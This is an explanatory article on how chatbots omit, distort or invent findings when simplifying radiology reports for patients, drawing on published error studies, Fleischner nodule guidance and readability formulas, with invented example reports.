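# Dropped and distorted findings when chatbots simplify medical reports for patients

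## Medical reports, incidental findings and plain-language versions

A simplified medical report is a plain-language version, for the patient, of a document that one clinician wrote for another, such as a scan report, test results or a discharge summary. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write many of these versions. Some hospitals run software that produces them, and some patients paste the original into a chatbot. The plain version is easier to read, but it can omit a finding or change its size, severity or degree of certainty. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in imaging reports.

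### The parts of an imaging report

A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting scans, usually writes the imaging report. In the UK, radiographers, sonographers and doctors from other specialties also write some reports, under the Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025). The intended reader is the referrer, the clinician who ordered the scan, who may be a family doctor or a hospital specialist. Authors who follow the standards tailor their conclusion to the individual referrer.

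*How to Read Your Chest CT Report*, a guide for patients on the American website RadiologyInfo.org, divides a report on a CT scan (computed tomography, which builds cross-sections of the body from X-rays) into six parts. The first four are short and mostly administrative, covering the type of exam, the reason for it, any earlier scans used for comparison, and the technique. In the fifth, the findings, the radiologist goes through the body region by region and notes what is normal and what is not. The sixth, the impression, which British radiologists often call the conclusion, briefly summarizes the most important results and gives any recommendations.

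*Patient Centric Summarization of Radiology Findings using Large Language Models* (Tariq, Fathizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 150 words in the findings section and 33 in the impression, across 6,970 chest CT reports from the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. Much of what a radiologist writes therefore never reaches the impression. This is deliberate. The Royal College of Radiologists wants a conclusion that is short, answers the referrer's question and avoids needless repetition.

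The patient guide gives the example of a 64-year-old man with a history of lung cancer who has a scan because of a new, persistent cough. The findings section begins with clear lungs, a heart of normal size and a normal chest wall. The important finding, a new 2 cm spot in the liver, comes last, under "upper abdomen". In the impression, the radiologist first says that nothing on the scan explains the cough, then calls the liver lesion "indeterminate", meaning that the radiologist cannot tell from this scan what it is, and recommends an MRI scan to rule out spread of the cancer.

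A doctor's next step can depend on a small detail in the report, such as the size in "7 mm solid nodule". A nodule is a small round spot in the lung. *Incidental pulmonary findings on CT in daily practice* (Masci, Giuliani and colleagues, 2025) sets out the guidelines of the Fleischner Society, an international group of chest-imaging specialists. Many radiologists use these guidelines. For a single solid nodule in a low-risk adult, a doctor orders no routine follow-up if it is below 6 mm and a repeat CT after 6 to 12 months if it is 6 to 8 mm. Above 8 mm, the doctor considers a scan at three months, a PET/CT or a tissue sample. The phrase "a small spot" could describe a nodule in any of these three size ranges.

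Severity words sort patients in the same way. The figures in *Implementation of the NHS England Lung Cancer Screening Programme over 5 years*, for example, include emphysema, a form of lung damage, only where it was moderate or severe. Certainty wording conveys how sure the radiologist is. In the sample report in *All About Your Radiology Report*, "likely reflect benign cysts" describes kidney lesions too small to identify, which the radiologist believes are harmless but cannot prove to be. The follow-up recommendation determines what happens next. The kidney lesions "do not need further work-up", while the man with the cough is advised to have an MRI.

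### Incidental findings

The man's liver lesion is an incidental finding, which is something a test shows that is unrelated to the reason for ordering it. The American College of Radiology's definition covers only a "mass or lesion", but Masci and colleagues include any abnormality outside the original question, and most researchers use this broader definition. The term describes how a finding was discovered and doesn't indicate how serious it is. The radiologist Jonas Ulin makes this point in a Swedish review by Li, Lagrange and colleagues (2026), *Prevalens av incidentella fynd vid datortomografi av thorax och buk*. Ulin notes that an abdominal CT shows the liver, kidneys, adrenal glands, blood vessels, spine and the bottom of the lungs, whether the doctor was looking for appendicitis or a kidney stone.

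Most incidental findings are benign and stay the same for years, such as a simple cyst in the liver or kidney, gallstones, or wear in the spine. A smaller share matters, such as a lung nodule that is an early cancer or a widened aorta (the body's main artery) that needs monitoring or surgery. Harmless and serious findings often look alike on a first scan, so radiologists recommend many follow-up scans.

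How often scans show an incidental finding depends on who is scanned and what researchers count. For CT in emergency departments, a meta-analysis of 69 studies found a rate of 31.3%. *Report-Documented Frequency and Spectrum of Incidental Findings on Emergency Abdominopelvic Computed Tomography* (Dhayihi, Abutaleb and colleagues, 2026) cites that rate and reports a lower one, 19.6% of 705 scans, at a Saudi hospital between 2023 and 2025. Radiologists had recommended further tests or follow-up for 48 patients, about a third of those with incidental findings, or roughly one scan in fifteen.

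Incidental findings are much more common in older patients. Among the European studies that Li and colleagues collected, one of unselected patients found incidental abnormalities on 3.4% of abdominal scans, while one of emergency patients with an average age of 82 found them on 75% of chest scans and 79% of abdominal scans. Differences in definition probably explain part of the gap. In the English lung screening programme, 77,185 of 114,430 people (67%) had at least one incidental finding. Calcium in the arteries of the heart was by far the most common (47.8%), compared with 1.72% for a widened aorta in the chest and 0.97% for lesions of the liver or spleen, according to *Implementation of the NHS England Lung Cancer Screening Programme over 5 years*. Scans of small body parts also show incidental findings. *Incidental findings associated with MRI of the hand and wrist* gives a rate of 22.9%,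 with 3.1% of scans showing something that needed investigation or treatment.

Few incidental findings are cancer. In *Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department*, Takayasu, Miyamoto and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15,347 emergency CT reports from a Japanese hospital and confirmed 25 unsuspected cancers, or 0.16%. The risk varies by organ. In an overview of systematic reviews, *Prevalence and outcomes of incidental imaging findings* (2018), fewer than 5% of incidental adrenal findings were malignant, compared with about a quarter of those in the kidney. A plain-language version that leaves out an incidental finding will therefore usually do no harm, but it will occasionally leave a patient unaware of something that needed follow-up.

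### Why patients now read these texts

For most of radiology's history, the referring clinician read the report and told the patient what was in it. In the United States, patients now often read it first. A rule under the 21st Century Cures Act, in force since April 2021, requires providers to put imaging reports online for patients immediately, with limited exceptions, according to *Patients' and Providers' Preferences and Perceptions for Imaging Information for Patients*. The Mayo Clinic held reports back for 36 hours until January 2022, when it dropped the delay. In *Inpatient and Outpatient Radiology Report Access After the 21st Century Cures Act*, Pollock, Tariq and colleagues (2025) found that the median time from release to opening fell from 4.9 hours to 1.1 hours among outpatients who opened their report within a day of its release. The median excludes patients who took longer, but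 at that speed some patients see a result before the clinician who ordered the test. Most patients seem to want this. In a survey of 8,139 US patients that Pollock and colleagues cite, 95.7% preferred to get results immediately, even if the clinician had not yet reviewed them.

England has been slower to release hospital scan reports to patients. The NHS App shows blood, urine and biopsy results ordered by a family doctor, and NHS's *Viewing test results* includes a warning that patients may see results nobody has yet discussed with them. Patients can also open scan reports, discharge documents and hospital letters that their surgery has added, according to NHS's *Viewing documents*. Users look at test results about 10 million times a month, by the NHS's count. For imaging reports that hospitals release directly, NHS England's *Guidance on patient digital notification of diagnostic imaging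 reports* recommends waiting four weeks after the radiologist has verified the report. The wait gives the referrer time to speak to the patient, and the automatic release is a safety net in case the referrer never does. One hospital trust, QVH, opened its radiology results to patients in February 2026 with a 28-day delay.

Elsewhere in Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation gives patients a legal right to their records, according to *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a review of 38 studies by Alabed, Anderson and colleagues (2026). Countries implement this right differently. Italy's electronic health record, set up in 2012 and reformed in 2023, includes radiology reports, but its use differs markedly between regions, according to *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*.

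Medical reports are hard for patients to read. A readability grade uses sentence and word length to estimate the school year a reader needs to have reached. Alabed and colleagues put the average original CT report at grade 13.4, which is university level, and give the average reading age in the UK as about nine years. Comprehension tests are more direct evidence of understanding. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, readers of original documents answered 62.2% of comprehension questions correctly, and only 53.7% when the document was an MRI report. Readers of versions simplified with ChatGPT answered 82.2% correctly overall. *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT* describes a simpler test, in which patients read a radiologist's report and named its main point. Their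 answer did not match the radiologist's in 40% of cases, compared with 27% when they read a ChatGPT summary.

### How a language model rewrites a report

A large language model writes one word, or fragment of a word, at a time. At each step it computes how likely every possible next word is, given the instruction (the prompt), the source report and what it has written so far. It adds one of the likely words and repeats until the text is complete. The probabilities come from patterns in the text on which its developers trained it. A simplified report is therefore new text, not the original with the hard words replaced. The source report makes faithful wording likely, and the result is mostly faithful, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that it includes every finding or reproduces a measurement such as "7 mm" correctly.

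When models simplify a report, they replace technical terms ("hepatic steatosis" becomes "fatty liver") and add definitions, explanations and analogies. Alabed and colleagues found that simplified reports are often longer than the originals, but a long version that looks thorough can still omit a finding.

Reports reach a model by two routes. In the first, a hospital or developer builds a tool that applies the same fixed prompt to every report. *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool* compared several prompts for one such tool, Rads-Lit. The bare instruction to simplify lowered the reading level only from grade 13.7 to 11.3, while five more detailed prompts all lowered it to about grade 6. Two reviewers then compared sample outputs for accuracy and picked the prompt "Interpret this radiology finding at the 5th grade level", preceded by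 a line describing the model as a health literacy tool. With a fixed prompt, developers can test the tool on hundreds of reports before any patient sees its output, and a clinician can check each version before release.

On the other route, the patient pastes the report into a chatbot. The patient chooses the model, the wording of the request, and whether to include the whole report or only the impression, and can then ask any follow-up question. No clinician sees the result unless the patient shows it to one. This route has been studied far less. In the 38 studies that Alabed and colleagues reviewed, researchers never tested patients using a model on their own reports. The researchers chose the prompts, and in 35 of the studies they used OpenAI's GPT models, most often GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

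### Omission, distortion and hallucination

Three kinds of error can separate a simplified report from its source. The sentence pairs below are invented.

An omission is something relevant in the source report that is absent from the simplified one. For example, the source might read "No pulmonary embolism. 7 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe," and the simplified version "Good news: there is no blood clot in your lungs." The simplified version is true but leaves out the nodule.

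A distorted finding still appears in the simplified version, but with a different size, severity, location or certainty. For example, "The ascending aorta is moderately dilated" might become "The main artery leaving your heart is very slightly wide."

A hallucination is a statement that the source report does not support. For example, if a report says "Simple cyst in the liver, no follow-up needed" and the chatbot simplifies it to "You have a harmless cyst in your liver and should have another scan in six months," the recommendation for another scan is a hallucination.

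Researchers classify these errors differently. Tariq and colleagues had radiologists mark missing information and hallucination separately, with no category for distortion, and when a model called a CT scan an X-ray, they labelled it a hallucination. Under the definitions above it is a distortion, because the model mentioned the scan but misnamed it. Alabed and colleagues combined inaccurate, missing and fabricated information into a single error rate, so readers cannot tell how many findings were omitted. Assessors may also judge the same change differently. If "7 mm nodule" becomes "a small spot", one may record a missing measurement, another an imprecise size, and a third no error.

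## How a finding is dropped or altered in simplification

A language model's simplification can drop or distort a report's content in at least six ways. The tool may give the model only part of the report, or set a word limit too low to cover everything in it. The model may replace a measurement with an adjective, swap a technical term for an everyday word with a different meaning, or state a finding more firmly than the radiologist did. It may also add advice or an explanation that nobody gave. Researchers have demonstrated all of these except the effect of word limits and the loss of measurements, which are still inferences.

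### A worked example

In this invented case, a 58-year-old woman who has never smoked has a CT scan because her doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. The radiologist writes:

> Findings: No filling defect in the pulmonary arteries. 7 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe. Ascending aorta mildly dilated, 41 mm. 15 mm simple cyst in the liver.
>
> Impression: No pulmonary embolism. 7 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe, likely benign. Repeat CT in 6 to 12 months.

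A faithful plain version takes 88 words:

> Your scan shows no blood clot in your lungs. It does show a solid nodule, a small round spot, in the upper part of your right lung. The nodule is 7 mm wide and probably harmless, but the radiologist recommends another CT scan in 6 to 12 months. The aorta, the main artery leaving your heart, is mildly widened, at 41 mm. Your liver has a 15 mm simple cyst, which is a pocket of fluid. The radiologist gives no advice about the aorta or the cyst.

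A tool that passes on only the impression and allows 50 words might produce this instead:

> Good news! Your scan shows no blood clot in your lungs. Doctors were worried that a clot was blocking an artery there, but all the arteries are clear. The scan also shows a tiny spot in your right lung. It is harmless and probably came from an old infection.

The short version is right about the clot, but it omits or alters everything else. The most serious loss is the repeat scan, which follows current guidance. The Fleischner Society last revised its nodule recommendations in 2017, according to Radiopaedia, and doctors still rely on that revision. *Navigating pulmonary nodules* (2026), a review for family doctors, takes its follow-up intervals from it, and Lam cites it in *Pulmonary nodule management*, an editorial in the same issue. For a nodule of this size, the review recommends the repeat scan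 at 6 to 12 months and another at 18 to 24 months if the nodule has not changed. The guideline does not cover lung cancer screening, people under 35, or anyone with a history of cancer or a weakened immune system, but none of these exclusions applies to the woman in the example.

Missing the scan probably wouldn't harm her, since the review puts the chance of cancer at less than 2% for a solid nodule under 8 mm. But if the nodule is cancer, the delay could greatly reduce her chance of survival. Five-year survival is about 65% for early-stage lung cancer and 10% for late-stage disease.

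### Partial input and word limits

The aorta and the cyst appear only in the findings section of the invented report, so a tool that gives the model only the impression loses both. The same happens when a patient pastes only the impression into a chatbot. No experiment is needed to establish this cause, because a model can't report a finding it never received. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, had six models summarize impressions alone. They reasoned that the impression is the distilled, actionable part of a report, and that earlier tools for patients had worked the same way.

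A model can also invent findings when its input is missing. Tang, Nagesh and colleagues (2024), in *Generating colloquial radiology reports with large language models*, tested Claude v1.3, a 2023 model, on 100 head CT reports and had it translate the findings and impression separately. In one report the findings section read only "Please see impression," but the model still produced several sentences of findings.

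A word limit causes omissions less directly. Original reports are already terse. The 500 radiology reports in *The ethics of simplification* had a median length of 88 words. A 50-word summary of such a report would have to leave things out even in the radiologist's own shorthand, and plain language usually takes more words. The answer to the doctor's question is the least likely to be cut, because radiologists tend to put it first in the impression and the prompt may also mention the reason for the scan. In the defective version, 28 of the 50 words concern the clot. It omits the repeat scan and the word "upper", although nodules in the upper lobes are about twice as likely to be malignant as those elsewhere.

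The claim that a model favours findings related to the original question is an inference. The nearest evidence comes from Tang and colleagues, who added the reason for the scan to their basic prompt and found that accuracy rose at every reading level. They suggest that the extra context helped focus the model. A model focused on a suspected clot might well describe the clot more accurately and say less about an unrelated nodule, but they did not test for that. Word limits are also a factor only when someone sets one.

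### Measurements, technical terms and certainty

The defective version replaces "7 mm" with "tiny", so the patient could not tell whether a later scan showed growth. No one knows how often models make this change, partly because evaluators may not count it as an error. Paschali and colleagues accepted "mild enlargement" in place of a specific size as a faithful paraphrase, as long as the summary preserved the condition, location, severity and certainty of each finding. Their choice is defensible because many patients would find the adjective clearer, but it means a model could drop every measurement in a report and still be scored as fully faithful.

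Replacing a technical term with the nearest everyday word can change a finding if the two words mean different things. Tang and colleagues noticed that their basic prompt turned "hematoma" into "blood clot". A hematoma is blood that has leaked out of a vessel and collected in the tissue, but many readers would take "blood clot" to mean a blockage inside a vessel. Doctors often treat such blockages with blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse. In the invented report, a radiologist would understand "solid" to mean that the nodule is dense throughout, unlike a hazy "ground-glass" nodule, which has its own follow-up schedule. The word "spot" loses this distinction because it could describe either type.

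One remedy is to give the model a definition of each term. Tang and colleagues used software to pick out the medical terms in a report, asked the model short questions such as "What does hematoma mean in a head CT scan?", and put the answers into the final prompt. Accuracy improved considerably. Looking up definitions in an outside source is riskier. *Improving Health Literacy through Lay Summarization of Radiological Reports* (2026) tested this and found that a wrong match or an unrelated definition could add information the report did not support.

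The evidence on certainty is better. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 800 sentences from the findings sections of chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they contained a word such as "suggests". Five models rewrote each sentence for a patient, and a model judge, GPT-5.4 mini, compared the certainty of the two versions. It detected a change in 12.5% of sentences from GPT-5.4 nano, the lowest rate of the five, and in 26.8% from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the highest. Across this task and plain paraphrasing, all the models except Llama 3.3 raised certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they lowered it. The change from "likely benign" to "harmless" in the invented example is also an increase in certainty.

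When the models rewrote whole findings sections, the rate fell to between 2% and 5%. The two figures are hard to compare because a full section contains many plain statements with no hedge to lose, and the judge could assess only sentences that still had a counterpart in the new text. Belem and colleagues had checked the judge against 129 human annotators on single sentences, but not on whole documents. A rewritten section is closer to what a patient would receive, but the rate for whole sections is less certain.

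Nobody has established why certainty tends to rise. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen scientific findings they already treat as true, and found no meaningful correlation. They suggest instead that models may pick up the confident style of popular writing, or that training on human preferences may favour decisive answers. Repeated paraphrasing makes the problem worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of medical sentences in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. Patients may be repeating a similar process when they keep asking a chatbot to simplify its last answer.

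### Added advice and reasons

The "old infection" in the defective version is made up. Infections do leave nodules behind, so the explanation is plausible, but the radiologist did not give it. Paschali and colleagues sorted 100 hallucinations from 66 summaries that GPT-5 mini, a 2025 model, wrote from impressions the researchers had deliberately altered. Most were things a doctor might well have said. Unsupported follow-up recommendations made up 45 of the 100, and added reasoning another 15. Only two were invented diseases, and none was an invented body part.

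In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace models' false statements to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns patterns from text, but some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of false statements will be at least roughly twice the rate at which it would misjudge whether a given statement is valid. Where facts cannot be learned, errors are therefore unavoidable unless the model declines to answer. In the second stage, developers refine the model and grade it on tests that mostly give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess.

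If a report doesn't include the radiologist's advice about a particular cyst, the model can only guess at it, much as it would have to guess a stranger's birthday. This is an inference from the work of Kalai and colleagues, who did not study medical reports. Their theory also does not explain omissions, because a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors by their definition.

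Advice that a model adds can be medically correct and still be a hallucination. If the model told the woman to have a second repeat scan at 18 to 24 months, that would match the Fleischner guideline, but her radiologist did not recommend it. The same advice could be wrong for a patient with a history of cancer, because the guideline excludes such patients.

### How the readability formula rewards omission

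Developers often judge a simplified report by its Flesch-Kincaid grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues produced this version for the US Navy in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas* (1975). They gave 531 enlisted personnel a reading test and then passages from training manuals with every fifth word missing. They assigned each passage the grade at which half the readers could fill in at least 35% of the gaps, then fitted an equation that predicted those grades from sentence and word length. They described their formulas as "specifically for Navy use" and accurate only to within one grade.

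The Flesch-Kincaid formula uses only counts from the new text and doesn't compare it with the source report, so an omission is not penalized and may even improve the score. The faithful version above has 88 words, 6 sentences and 136 syllables, counting numbers and units as a person would read them aloud. Its grade is 0.39 × 14.67 + 11.8 × 1.545 − 15.59, or 8.4. Without the sentence that gives the nodule's size and the repeat scan, the grade is 0.39 × 13.4 + 11.8 × 1.463 − 15.59, or 6.9.

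| Version of the invented report | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful version | 88 | 6 | 136 | 8.4 |
| Without the nodule's size and repeat scan | 67 | 5 | 98 | 6.9 |
| Without the liver cyst | 75 | 5 | 115 | 8.4 |
| Defective 50-word version | 50 | 5 | 64 | 3.4 |

Removing the harmless cyst doesn't change the text's reading grade level, but removing the follow-up advice lowers it by a grade and a half, because that sentence is long and contains "radiologist", "recommends" and "millimeters". The version without the advice therefore gets the best readability score of all, even though it is defective.

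Text can also get a good readability score and be nonsense. Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, put a full stop at a random place in a tenth of the sentences produced by a simplification system. The average Flesch-Kincaid grade fell from 5.0 to 4.5. When they did this to every sentence and also replaced each sentence's longest word with "the", the grade fell to 0.2.

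The formula is a weak measure even of reading difficulty. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) compared eight readability measures with people's ratings of plain-language summaries and found that most, including Flesch-Kincaid, correlated poorly with the ratings. Medical reports are especially awkward to score because, as Alabed and colleagues point out, abbreviations, numbers and odd punctuation make it hard for software to tell where a sentence ends. Different formulas also give different grades to the same text. The 500 reports in *The ethics of simplification* had a median grade of 11.7 by Flesch-Kincaid and 14.2 by another common index.

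A better measure of whether simplified text keeps the original meaning would help, but according to *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (2023), the field has no standard one. Some developers therefore consider more than the reading grade level. The Rads-Lit team, for example, chose its prompt for accuracy, even though another prompt produced text at a lower grade level.

### Accuracy at four reading levels

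If simpler text tends to lose content, accuracy should fall as the target reading level falls. In an early study of this, Tang and colleagues asked Claude v1.3 to rewrite their 100 head CT reports at fifth-grade, eighth-grade, twelfth-grade and college level. They used a basic prompt with five example translations by a radiologist, and an enhanced prompt that added definitions of medical terms and the reason for the scan. A radiologist then marked each translation as accurate or inaccurate.

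| Target level | Findings, basic prompt | Findings, enhanced prompt | Impression, basic prompt | Impression, enhanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth grade | 60% | 83% | 82% | 90% |
| Eighth grade | 65% | 88% | 83% | 93% |
| Twelfth grade | 68% | 87% | 84% | 94% |
| College | 68.7% | 87% | 91% | 98% |

Accuracy generally rose with the reading level, but not by much. For the findings section, accuracy was about nine points higher at college level than at fifth-grade level with the basic prompt, and four points higher with the enhanced one. With 100 reports, differences of that size could be partly chance. The prompt mattered more. At fifth-grade level, accuracy was 23 points higher with the enhanced prompt than with the basic one. Tang and colleagues recommend an eighth-grade level because higher levels added little accuracy.

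Simplifications of the findings section were worse than those of the impression in every comparison, possibly because the findings section is longer. A tool that uses only the impression will make fewer mistakes in what it writes, but it will miss anything the radiologist reported only in the findings.

The radiologists also marked translations as potentially harmful if they might leave out something important or include something incorrect. For findings sections translated to an eighth-grade level, the share marked potentially harmful fell from 36% with the basic prompt to 10% with the definitions added. The authors considered the remaining risk too high for clinical use without further checks. These percentages are for one early model, and newer models would probably do better. The single label "accurate" also doesn't show how many of the failures were omissions.

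### Is leaving out a harmless cyst an error?

Few people would defend leaving out the woman's nodule, but the liver cyst is harder to judge, and researchers have designed their tools around opposite answers. Tang and colleagues wanted a concise translation that "comments primarily on the abnormal aspects" of a report. In one of their examples, the model dropped a sentence ruling out further bleeding, a stroke or a mass, and they saw no problem because the sentence described only normal findings. A patient afraid of a brain tumour might disagree. In *Improving Patient Communication by Simplifying AI-Generated Dental Radiology Reports With ChatGPT*, researchers instead told GPT-4 in 2024, "Do not leave out any information or content." Under Paschali and colleagues' criteria, which fall in between, a summary would fail if it dropped a cyst mentioned in the impression, but could pass if it kept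 the cyst and dropped its exact size.

The argument for leaving out harmless findings is that they take up attention. Alabed and colleagues note that doctors may spend appointment time explaining minor, irrelevant incidental findings, which leaves less time for the patient's actual problem. They also warn that longer simplified reports can overload the reader. A patient may remember a trivial finding instead of the important one.

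The main objection to letting a chatbot leave out findings is that it would then decide which ones matter. A radiologist who writes "simple cyst" has made a diagnosis, while one who writes "cystic lesion" has not. Models tend to blur such distinctions, so a model allowed to omit cysts may also omit a lesion that the radiologist has not diagnosed. A finding that is irrelevant today may also matter later. Alabed and colleagues raise this worry about radiologists who might leave findings out of their reports to avoid questions from patients, and it applies equally to software.

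One possible rule would let a tool leave out a finding only if the radiologist identified it as definitely benign, recommended nothing further, did not call it new or growing, and did not connect it with the reason for the scan. The tool would keep every other finding, along with its size, severity, certainty and follow-up. It would keep the nodule because it needs a repeat scan, and the aorta because "mildly dilated" does not mean harmless. It could leave out the simple cyst, but not a "low-density lesion, likely a cyst".

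The rule still depends on judgment, because someone has to list the terms that count as definitely benign. A more cautious tool could keep the harmless findings and group them in a line at the end. In the faithful version above, the cyst takes 13 words. Even with clear criteria, reviewers can disagree. When two radiologists independently applied the faithfulness criteria of Paschali and colleagues to the same 105 summaries, their agreement was only 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Two studies of the same model can therefore report different error rates because one team counts the missing cyst as an error and the other does not.

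## Error rates when clinicians check simplified imaging reports

Most evidence on these errors comes from clinicians who read a source report and its simplified version side by side. Researchers typically have a model simplify a few dozen to a few hundred reports. They then ask two or three radiologists to rate their agreement that each version is accurate, complete and unlikely to cause harm, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In some studies the radiologists also mark wrong passages and list what is missing. These notes are more informative than the ratings because a version with one wrong sentence can still receive a 4 for accuracy.

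### An early test of ChatGPT

*ChatGPT makes medicine easy to swallow* (Jeblick, Schachtner and colleagues, 2023), which later researchers use as a baseline, already showed the gap between ratings and marked errors. The team ran the test at a Munich hospital in December 2022, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A radiologist wrote three fictitious reports, on a knee MRI, a head MRI and a whole-body CT scan for cancer. ChatGPT produced 15 versions of each when asked to explain it to a child. Fifteen radiologists each received one version of every report.

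The typical radiologist agreed that the simplified reports were correct and complete, and disagreed that they would lead patients to harmful conclusions. But the radiologists also highlighted incorrect passages in 23 of the 45 reports (51%), and listed missing information for 10 (22%) and potentially harmful conclusions that patients might draw from 16 (36%).

Some of the errors were serious. ChatGPT often misread "DD", short for differential diagnosis, a list of possible explanations. In one version it presented a mass as a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, when the radiologist had only raised the possibility. It called a goitre, an enlarged thyroid, an infection in one version and an "extra thyroid gland" in another. It described a brain mass that had almost doubled in size, to 22 mm, as a "small, abnormal growth that has gotten bigger".

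Only one radiologist read each version, so a high error count could reflect a bad version or a strict reader. The chatbot is also long out of date, and few hospitals would ask for a text suitable for a child. The 51% is therefore a poor guide to current tools. But many later studies published only average ratings, which don't show how many versions contained errors, so their error rates could be just as high.

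### The pooled results

Alabed and colleagues combined 38 studies, published between 2022 and 2025, that covered 12,922 simplified reports. Clinicians rated the output in 32 of the studies, and the median panel had three members.

| Measure | Pooled result | 95% confidence interval | Studies | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (out of 5) | 4.45 | 4.27 to 4.63 | 27 | 11,400 |
| Completeness (out of 5) | 4.53 | 4.30 to 4.76 | 14 | 1,113 |
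| Fit to release to the patient (out of 5) | 3.93 | 3.10 to 4.77 | 3 | 165 |
| No potential for harm (out of 5) | 3.79 | 3.10 to 4.51 | 6 | 122 |
| Any error | 7.2% | 5.1% to 10.0% | 13 | 7,774 |
| Clinically significant error | 0.9% | 0.6% to 1.5% | 2 | 4,037 |

Clinicians gave lower scores for safety and fitness for release than for accuracy. The lower scores come from a handful of small studies, so the difference could partly reflect which studies measured safety and fitness for release. However, the same pattern appears within the evaluation of the Rads-Lit tool, *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool*. Radiologists agreed that the output was accurate in 85% of their ratings and complete in 83%, but were comfortable giving it to patients unsupervised in only 77%. Alabed and colleagues attribute the caution to fears of errors, oversimplification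 and anxiety when a patient reads the text alone.

The 7.2% error rate is higher than the 4.5% obtained by dividing the 353 faulty reports by the 7,774 in the 13 studies. The difference comes from how Alabed and colleagues weighted the studies. Simple division gives the largest studies the most influence. One study of MRI reports supplied 6,174 of the 12,922 reports in the review, while the smallest studies had three each. The large study is almost certainly among the 13, because the other 37 studies have only 6,748 reports between them. If its error rate was low, it would reduce the simple percentage.

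Alabed and colleagues used a random-effects model instead. This kind of model assumes that each study has its own true error rate, because the tools, prompts, reports and raters differ, and it estimates the average of those rates. In the standard version, each study's weight is

weight = 1 / (v + τ²)

where v is the uncertainty due to the study's limited size and τ² is the variance of the true rates between studies. A large study has a small v and would normally get a much larger weight. But if the studies differ greatly, τ² is much bigger than v for all of them, and large and small studies count almost equally. Suppose one study finds 30 faulty reports in 1,000 (3%) and another finds 6 in 50 (12%). Simple division gives 36 in 1,050, or 3.4%, while equal weights give 7.5%.

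The random-effects figure is the better summary of what a typical study found, but it doesn't predict the error rate at a particular hospital. The interval of 5.1% to 10.0% reflects uncertainty about the average, and the rates in individual studies can fall well outside it. Alabed and colleagues describe the variation between studies as very high and advise caution with all the pooled estimates.

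The figure for clinically significant errors is weaker still, because it depends on 38 faulty reports in two studies. The 0.9% and 7.2% rates come from different sets of studies, so dividing one by the other doesn't show that one error in eight is serious. Alabed and colleagues also describe clinically significant errors as ones that could alter the diagnosis or its severity. A simplified report that correctly described a lung nodule but left out the repeat scan would change neither, so a rater might not count it.

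Nearly all the studies used OpenAI models. Clinicians rated GPT-4 higher for accuracy than the older GPT-3.5, with average scores of 4.77 and 4.09. The pooled results therefore combine models of differing accuracy, and newer models may well make fewer errors.

### Counting reports, findings or sentences

Both pooled error rates are shares of reports, so a simplified report counts once whether it has one error or six. The rate per finding would be lower, because most reports contain several findings. Serna, Sohn and Yu measured both rates in *Evaluating the Accuracy and Safety of Patient-friendly Complete Radiology Reports*. They had OpenAI's o3-mini, a 2025 model, simplify 20 synthetic reports containing 99 findings, using three prompts. With each prompt, one finding had a clinically significant hallucination, which is 1% of the findings but 5% of the reports.

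In the same study, a radiologist judged 94.6% of the descriptions of findings to be medically accurate with the best prompt. If the remaining 5.4% were scattered at random across reports with five findings each, about 24% of reports would contain at least one imperfect description (1 − 0.946⁵).

Error rates are lower still when counted by sentence. In *Generative Pre-trained Transformer 4 makes cardiovascular magnetic resonance reports easy to understand*, two experts checked GPT-4's versions of heart MRI reports and marked 25 of 2,252 sentences (1.1%, though the paper prints 0.01%) as incorrect or lacking relevant information. Most of their comments concerned medical terms that GPT-4 had misinterpreted, usually by understating a finding. For example, it described a heart wall up to 19 mm thick as "a bit thick". Sentence counts work well for errors like this, but they measure omissions poorly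 because a finding that is left out completely has no sentence to mark.

### Summaries and full-length versions at the Royal Marsden

*Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging* (Ribeiro, Husson and colleagues, 2026) compared short summaries with plain versions of the whole report at the Royal Marsden, a specialist cancer hospital in London. GPT-4 wrote both versions of 60 CT reports, 30 from patients with lung cancer and 30 from patients with bowel cancer. Three radiologists reviewed the lung reports and three others the bowel reports.

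The two panels reached opposite conclusions. For lung cancer, the radiologists rated the summaries higher for factual correctness, relevant clinical information, readability and benefit to patients, and thought the full-length versions were more likely to contain something harmful. For bowel cancer, the full-length versions did better on all five questions. When Ribeiro and colleagues combined the two groups, neither version had a significant advantage.

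The radiologists could also add comments, which Ribeiro and colleagues sorted by type. Three patient representatives reviewed a smaller set of reports and also contributed to the totals.

| Type of comment | Lung, summary | Lung, full-length | Bowel, summary | Bowel, full-length | Patient representatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factually incorrect | 4 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 28 |
| Complex terminology | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
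| Adds confusion | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Missing information | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
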